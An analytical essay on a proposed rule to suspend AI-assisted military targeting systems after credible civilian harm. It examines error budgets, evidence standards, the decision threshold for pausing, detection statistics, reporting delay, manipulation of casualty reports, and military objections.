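The two sides in a war also have opposite reasons to distort the evidence. The military that uses a targeting system gains by withholding evidence that would trigger oversight, while the side under attack gains by inflating the toll to trigger it. In occupied Ukraine, Russian authorities can do both, publishing claims about Ukrainian attacks while denying the UN access to check them. Suppose a rule paused a Ukrainian targeting system after 50 civilian deaths in occupied territory in one month. For October 2026, Russia's figure of at least 90 dead would trigger the pause if they were all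 civilians, but the UN's 12 verified deaths would not. If Russia's figures counted, Russia could pause a Ukrainian system merely by announcing a high enough toll. If only verified deaths counted, Ukraine could exceed the limit several times over without a pause, because Russia keeps UN investigators out.

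## A proposed rule to suspend AI targeting after grave civilian harm

In a July 2026 article for Foreign Policy In Focus, the journalist Brian Hudson urged the US Congress to adopt a "civilian stop rule" for AI-assisted targeting. If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm involving an AI system, the military would have to suspend the system "in comparable missions" for a time. An independent reviewer would examine the data and the approval process, and the government would have to publicly explain the system's role.

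Hudson writes that civilian deaths do not automatically lead to any of these steps today. The proposed rule would not ban military AI or treat every civilian death as proof of a crime. It resembles the hypothetical ten-death rule, but it defines its threshold with adjectives instead of a number of deaths.

### The software error budget

The idea comes from software engineering, where an *error budget* is the amount of failure that a team agrees to tolerate. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, shows how Google might apply one to a mobile game. The team sets a target, such as handling 99.9 percent of requests correctly, and the budget is the remainder:

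error budget = 1 − target

If the game receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks, 1,000 of them may fail. If more fail, the team stops releasing changes, except for urgent repairs and security fixes, until the game meets its target again. A single incident that causes more than 200 failures, 20 percent of the allowed number, requires an investigation and at least one top-priority repair, but it does not stop releases.

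Hudson's rule is much stricter than Google's freeze, which stops changes to the game while people go on playing it. The military equivalent of Google's freeze would be to keep using Maven but add no new features. Google's freeze also depends on a running total, whereas one terrible strike could be enough to suspend a targeting system under Hudson's rule.

Freezing changes makes sense for software because, in Thurgood's example, changes cause roughly 70 percent of outages. A targeting system can instead fail because nobody updated an old record, as happened at Minab. Google's freeze also covers changes to data, so a military that copied it exactly might delay the correction it needed.

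A web service also logs its own failures, so the team has a count within minutes. Some errors still end up in the wrong category, and under Thurgood's policy, disputes about the budget go to the company's chief technology officer. A senior Pentagon official in that role would have a stake in the outcome. An error budget also raises a moral problem because, unlike Hudson's rule, it permits failures up to a limit. Officers could treat a budget of civilian deaths as a quota, which was Schmitt's worry about Israel's daily limit of 500.

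### What the rule leaves undefined

Hudson does not define "credible", "grave" or "comparable missions". For "credible", Congress could borrow OHCHR's "reasonable grounds to believe", the US military's "more likely than not", or Airwars' requirement of two credible sources for a "fair" grade. Applying these standards to the same evidence can lead to different conclusions. Suppose two local news sites independently name 12 people who died in a house, but the US strike log has no entry for that district. Airwars might grade the evidence as fair, while the military would probably reject the report.

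"Grave" could be defined by the number of deaths or by the kind of place hit, so that any strike on a working school or hospital would count. Only the definition based on place would cover a strike on a school that happened to be empty, even though that strike might have the same cause as one that killed many people.

Even "the relevant system" is ambiguous, because several systems can contribute to one targeting decision. If a database supplied a wrong description of a target, Claude summarised it and Maven ranked the target, suspending Claude alone would leave the wrong description in use.

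The phrase "comparable missions" probably matters most. On a day with 340 planned strikes, it might cover 5 strikes on naval buildings in one province, 150 strikes on buildings from the same database, or all 340. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a US policy report, warns that a targeting model trained in one environment can give confident but wrong answers in another, with no sign that anything has changed. Missions that look alike to a planner may therefore differ in ways that affect the model's accuracy.

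### Red Cross advice and iterative assessment

The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence in the Military* (2025) similarly recommends that militaries be able to suspend an AI system that supports decisions about force if a problem affects reliability, safety or legal compliance. The suspension would last until someone has modified, re-tested and re-reviewed the system. The submission also recommends that militaries promptly review how reliable a system's output was, how people responded to it and how the system's use affected civilians. Developers should re-test the system if these reviews or battle damage assessments show worse results than expected.

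This advice covers more than Hudson's rule, since a reliability problem could justify a suspension before anyone had died. It is also easier to ignore, because the ICRC does not specify how much harm requires a suspension, how quickly it must happen, or whether anyone outside the military must take part. The ICRC does say that armed forces should use such systems only for tasks and contexts in which they have rigorously tested them, which is a reasonable starting point for deciding which missions are comparable.

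*Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) describes two hypothetical failures that careful testing had missed. In one, autonomous drones mistake civilians for targets because of patterns on traditional clothing seen from a particular angle. Several platoons have such accidents over a month, and each may dismiss its own as a freak event. In the other, officers under pressure write urgent-sounding prompts to a language model, which responds by favouring speed over accuracy. A month later, an outside group reveals in a report that many of the approved targets were civilians.

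Neither system had changed, so a rule requiring a new review only after a modification would not have applied. Kwik therefore wants legal approval to remain provisional and units to share reports with each other and their superiors so that someone can see the pattern. The systems could also log every input and output, like an aircraft's flight recorder.

Kwik then asks what a platoon commander should do about the drones before anyone knows about the clothing. The commander could reasonably ground them, fly them only where extra surveillance finds no local civilians, or keep them for defence in places without civilians. Flying them whenever nobody nearby is wearing distinctive clothes would be unreasonable, because the reports show only that the victims were local civilians. For the language model, the only safe response is immediate suspension, since nobody can tell which of its answers are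 wrong.

This reasoning suggests defining "comparable missions" as every mission that the fault could plausibly affect, given what investigators know so far. The suspension would start broad and shrink as they learned more. Commanders would dislike that it was broadest when the evidence was weakest.

Kwik presents the approach as good practice, not a binding rule. Margulies (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, argues that systemic efforts to reduce harm are part of the legal duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians. If so, a stop rule would have a firmer basis than policy alone. Kwik accepts this only under the more permissive readings of the law, but argues that continuing unchanged becomes unreasonable once commanders have good evidence of a fault.

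Kwik also notes that a commander who did not know of a risk lacks the state of mind needed for criminal liability. Commanders therefore have a reason not to look for civilian deaths, and a rule that suspends AI targeting after such deaths would give them another. Congress could offset this by also requiring suspension when no review was done.

Human Rights Watch says withdrawing a system already in service is not a sufficient safeguard, because the military would be learning about the system by using it on real people. It wants an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states adopt guarantees on data, human control and reliability. A moratorium would not depend on counting deaths, and it would protect the people who would otherwise die before a suspension rule took effect. But people chose wrong targets long before AI, so a moratorium would save lives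 only if the methods that replaced AI killed fewer civilians, or if slower planning led to fewer strikes.

### The 2027 US defence bill

Congress has considered broader limits in its annual defence policy bill. According to Hudson, the House Armed Services Committee's version would make the Pentagon extend its AI policy to systems that influence planning, target development, weapon selection and recommendations to attack. It would not suspend a system after a disaster or guarantee the public an explanation.

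The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own version on June 10, 2026. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would require human supervision, a way to intervene or shut a system down, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, although this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

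The Senate draft would therefore supply an off switch and a record of what went wrong, both of which a stop rule needs. The provisions the association describes do not specify how much civilian harm should trigger the switch's use.

Neither text was law by mid-October. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill the full House had passed with one that had cleared only the Senate committee. The Senate bill is S. 4784, according to *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of a separate spending bill.

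### When a pause is worth its cost

A stop rule has to take effect before anyone is sure what went wrong. Let p be the probability that the system has a fault that investigators could find and fix during a pause. Let C_pause be the harm from pausing a sound system, since targets may escape, soldiers may lose support, and a missile launcher that survives may kill civilians elsewhere. Let C_miss be the harm from leaving a faulty system in use, which is mainly more civilian deaths.

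A pause is a mistake only if the system is sound, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_pause. Carrying on is a mistake only if the system is faulty, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. The military should pause when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_pause

which is the same as

p > C_pause / (C_pause + C_miss)

If a missed fault does nine times as much harm as a needless pause, the threshold for pausing is 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.1, or 10 percent. The military should then pause a system with an 11 percent chance of being faulty, even though the system is probably sound. Waiting for proof would make sense only if needless pauses were far more harmful than missed faults.

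The answer depends heavily on who chooses the costs, as these invented valuations illustrate.

| Whose valuation | C_pause | C_miss | Pause if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commander expecting a missile attack | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Someone who weighs both mistakes equally | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A legislator worried about another Minab | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| A family living beside a possible target | 1 | 99 | 1% |

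Commanders know most about the harm a pause would do, but they have a reason to exaggerate it. Foreign civilians suffer most of the harm from a missed fault and have no say. Congress could set the ratio in advance and leave officials to estimate only p. That would prevent a command from loosening its limit during a war, as Israel's high command did when it dropped the daily limit after two days. One ratio would not suit every strike, however. A strike on a barracks that has stood in the same place for 20 years can usually wait a day, unlike one on a launcher about to fire.

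A shorter pause lowers the threshold. If pausing a sound system for three days causes a loss of 0.1 instead of 1, the military should pause when p is above 0.1 ÷ 9.1, or about 1 percent. This assumes that investigators can usually find a fault within three days and extend the pause if they do. If they need three months, a three-day pause achieves very little.

### Can a count of incidents reveal a fault?

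Suppose that 1,000 strikes with a sound system normally lead to 2 incidents of civilian harm, and that 1,000 strikes with a faulty system lead to 4. If incidents happen independently and m is the expected number, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k incidents:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

An alarm set at 5 incidents would go off in 5 percent of such periods if the system were sound, and in only 37 percent if it were faulty. With counts this small, chance fairly often sets off the alarm for a sound system and often keeps it from going off for a faulty one.

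| Strikes | Share of incidents reported | Expected reports (sound / faulty) | Alarm at | False alarms | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | All | 2 / 4 | 5 | 5% | 37% |
| 1,000 | Half | 1 / 2 | 5 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 1,000 | Half | 1 / 2 | 4 | 2% | 14% |
| 4,000 | All | 8 / 16 | 14 | 3% | 73% |
| 4,000 | Half | 4 / 8 | 14 | Under 0.1% | 3% |

Waiting for 4,000 strikes before checking helps a great deal if every incident is reported to the monitor. Checking every 1,000 strikes with an alarm threshold of 5 would catch slightly more faults over the same 4,000 strikes (84 percent), but would raise the risk of at least one false alarm to about 20 percent. Over 13 such checks, roughly the whole Iran campaign, a faulty system would almost certainly set off the alarm at least once, but a sound system would also have about an even chance of doing so.

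How many incidents justify a pause also depends on how likely a fault seemed beforehand. If 10 percent of systems have this fault, 2 incidents in 1,000 strikes lower the probability that the system is faulty to 6 percent, and 3 raise it to 11 percent. If leaving a faulty system running is nine times as bad as pausing a sound one, the military should pause once that probability passes 10 percent, which here happens at the third incident. A sound system would also reach 3 incidents in about a third of 1,000-strike periods. If only 2 percent of systems have the fault, the probability after 5 incidents is still 8 percent, and the military should wait for a sixth.

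Real incidents would be harder to interpret. One bad target list can cause several in a day, which makes counts vary more than the Poisson formula assumes. Some deaths are also weak evidence about the system, such as those in Hathaway and Khan's files that involved secondary explosions or people who arrived late. A targeting model could hardly have predicted a passing motorcyclist, though it might have predicted some of the explosions.

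The normal rate must also come from the same kind of source as the count. The coalition's own figures for Iraq imply that about 6 in every 1,000 strikes killed civilians, while Khan and Gopal's survey implies about 200. A trigger that compared field investigators' reports with the official rate would go off almost immediately, even if the system was sound.

### Unknown reporting and delay

If officials know that half of all incidents go unreported, they can lower the alarm threshold, although the alarm will still catch fewer faults than it would with full reporting. But they usually do not know the reporting rate. Over 4,000 strikes, a faulty system with half its incidents reported is expected to produce 8 reports, the same number as a sound system with all its incidents reported, so no threshold can separate the two. If phone service returns and reporting doubles, a sound system will appear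 to have just developed a fault.

Researchers have estimated the share of deaths that were reported in some wars, such as 59 to 65 percent of violent deaths in Gaza, but the estimates came months later and covered one period.

Delay makes this worse. US forces carried out 13,500 strikes in Iran in 40 days, or about 340 a day. (The 13,500 figure is so close to Admiral Cooper's 13,629 munitions that it may count munitions, in which case there were fewer strikes.) At that pace, 1,000 strikes take three days and 4,000 take twelve. If reports then take 14 days to arrive, the military carries out some 4,700 more strikes before they do. With a faulty system, those strikes would cause about 19 incidents, 9 or 10 of them due to the fault.

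The 4,000-strike trigger would therefore go off on day 26 of a 40-day campaign at the earliest. If reports took four weeks, it would go off as the campaign ended. The Pentagon's casualty figures for Yemen took more than a year to reach Congress, so a trigger that relied on such figures could protect people only in a later war.

### Faking and hiding harm

A suspension trigger gives each report of civilian deaths military value, because an enemy can use false reports to help set it off. Suppose the trigger is set at 5 incidents in 1,000 strikes and an enemy gets 3 false reports accepted. Only 2 real incidents would then set it off, and the chance of a false alarm for a sound system would rise from 5 percent to 59 percent. Forging three convincing reports would probably cost the enemy far less than buying an air defence battery.

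The enemy could also arrange for real deaths. It might store rockets under a school, wait for a strike, and gain both the propaganda and the pause. Or it might attack the software. Kwik describes attacks in which an adversary feeds a model misleading inputs that exploit a weakness the model's owner may not know about. An enemy could use such a weakness to make the system misidentify civilians as targets. The pause would then be justified, because the military would have a real weakness to fix.

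The military using the system can distort the count less visibly by classing the dead as fighters, attributing a strike to an ally or closing reports for lack of detail. It can also hide the software's role. If an officer copies coordinates from an AI recommendation into a separate planning file, the log may show that a human chose the target. Hiding half of the incidents would cut the chance of catching a fault from 37 percent to 5 percent if nobody adjusted the alarm.

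### Which evidence should set off a pause?

| Trigger | Likely delay | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Official finding of responsibility | Months or years | The military postpones or rejects the finding |
| Independent allegation | Hours or days | The enemy invents or exaggerates deaths |
| Agreement between sources | Days or weeks | One side sets up sources that repeat its claims, or silences a real one |
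| Range of estimates | Days or weeks | Either side adds an extreme claim to widen the range |
| Short automatic pause, then review | Hours for the pause, days for the review | The enemy times a claim for a key operation, or the military withholds records from the reviewer |
| Facts about the targeting process | Minutes or a day | Officers complete checks without care or weaken their settings |

An official finding is hard for the enemy to manipulate, but the institution under scrutiny decides when to issue it. Independent allegations usually appear much sooner. To filter out fabricated ones, a rule could count an allegation only if the military had used a weapon nearby around the time of the alleged harm. The rule could also require the military to give its strike records to an inspector within a day. The inspector would have to check strikes recorded over a wide area, because US strike logs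 have contained large location errors.

Requiring sources to agree reduces false alarms but misses more grave incidents. Suppose each of two independent sources reports 60 percent of grave incidents and gives a false report in 10 percent of the cases where none occurred. If the rule requires both sources, it catches 36 percent of the grave incidents and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the other cases. If either source is enough, it catches 84 percent, with false alarms in 19 percent. These figures hold only if the sources work separately. If one copies the other, requiring both gives the same results as relying on one.

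Estimating deaths as a range allows a graded response. If the threshold is ten deaths, an estimate of 12 to 20 could suspend the system, while an estimate of 6 to 14 could require a second officer to approve each of its recommendations. This reflects the uncertainty more honestly than choosing a midpoint. But in a disputed war many ranges will include the threshold, so the military would have to be able to sustain the intermediate response for weeks.

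A short automatic pause allows time to improve poor evidence, but it is difficult to decide what should happen when the pause ends. If the system restarts by default, the military can wait for the deadline, while if it stays off, a slow reviewer can keep it off indefinitely. A better default would depend on who caused the delay. The system would stay off until the military had delivered its records, and restart if the reviewer had held them for three days without finding signs of a fault.

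Short pauses can take up much of a campaign if they are frequent. Suppose the monitor checks the count every 1,000 strikes, or about every three days, and each alarm leads to a three-day pause. A sound system would spend about 5 percent of the campaign paused if the alarm were set at 5 incidents, and nearly a quarter if it were set at 3.

Triggers based on the targeting process do not depend on a death count. Software can block a target whose newest image is too old, or suspend a whole category of missions if officers have bypassed more than, say, 1 percent of the warnings. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), officers are supposed to consult imagery from a second agency before an attack when the Defense Intelligence Agency's information on the target is out of date. This step would suit such a trigger because a log can show the same evening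 whether officers followed it. The article also argues that the legal duty to verify a target extends to the reliability of any AI that helped select it, so a missing reliability test could be another trigger.

These facts are also far more numerous than incidents. A set of 1,000 strikes may include 2 or 4 incidents of civilian harm, many of them unreported, but it has 1,000 image dates. If 100 of the images are too old, the problem is clear without a Poisson calculation.

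A strike can pass every check and still kill a family. With the Palantir tool described by Air & Space Forces Magazine, commanders also choose which lists to search around a target, apart from the no-strike list. A log entry of only "passed" doesn't show how thorough the search was, so the log must also record which lists the tool searched and how far from the target it searched.

Most routine suspensions should therefore come from process triggers, because they act before a strike and rely on dates, which neither side can dispute for long. Reports of deaths are still necessary for finding faults that nobody thought to check for, such as Kwik's clothing pattern. For those faults, a short pause after a well-supported allegation seems better than waiting for an official finding or a large death count.

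### Military objections

Commanders would object that a stop rule rewards an enemy for hiding among civilians. This is the most serious objection, because the rule could then increase the harm it is meant to reduce. Suspending only one tool weakens the incentive, since targeting would slow but attacks could continue. The military could also keep the exact threshold secret and file it with an inspector, but Hudson wants a public rule, and outsiders could not check a secret number. Process triggers, such as outdated US imagery or an American officer skipping a check, help most because an enemy cannot cause them.

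Good records would also help a military answer false claims quickly. War on the Rocks argues more broadly that efforts to reduce civilian harm can limit disinformation and make more efficient use of munitions.

Another objection is that whatever replaces the AI may be worse. The technology commentator Ben Van Roo, in *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, compares Minab to a crash in which a human driver runs a red light and hits a self-driving Tesla, but the headlines are about the Tesla. On this view, outdated intelligence produced by humans caused the attack on the school, and people blame AI because it was present. If so, suspending Maven would leave planners with the same database and fewer tools for noticing a mistake.

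Whether suspending the system leads to more deaths depends on how many strikes continue. Suppose the system causes 4 incidents in 1,000 strikes and planners without it cause 6. At 340 strikes a day, the suspension raises the daily average from 1.4 incidents to 2. But if planners can prepare only 100 strikes a day by hand, the average falls to 0.6. The suspension reduces incidents if there are fewer than about 230 strikes a day. The military would see the reduction in strikes as a drawback, and some of the strikes not carried out might have saved lives.

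The real problem may be the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, as an article in Lawfare argues. That is a good reason to write a broader rule than Hudson's. If the likely fault is an outdated record, the suspension should cover every target that depends on similar records, including those staff selected without AI.

Finally, tracking harm takes drones and analysts away from other work, as Kwik acknowledges. Examining a random sample of strikes would need fewer of them, but it wouldn't reveal a faulty system if incidents are as rare as 2 or 4 in 1,000 strikes. A sample of 200 would then contain fewer than one incident on average, whether the system was sound or faulty. Sampling works when harm is common, which is why 65 strikes were enough to reveal the gap in Iraq. When harm is rare, the military would need to follow up every credible report, which would take more than one person on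 Central Command's civilian harm team.
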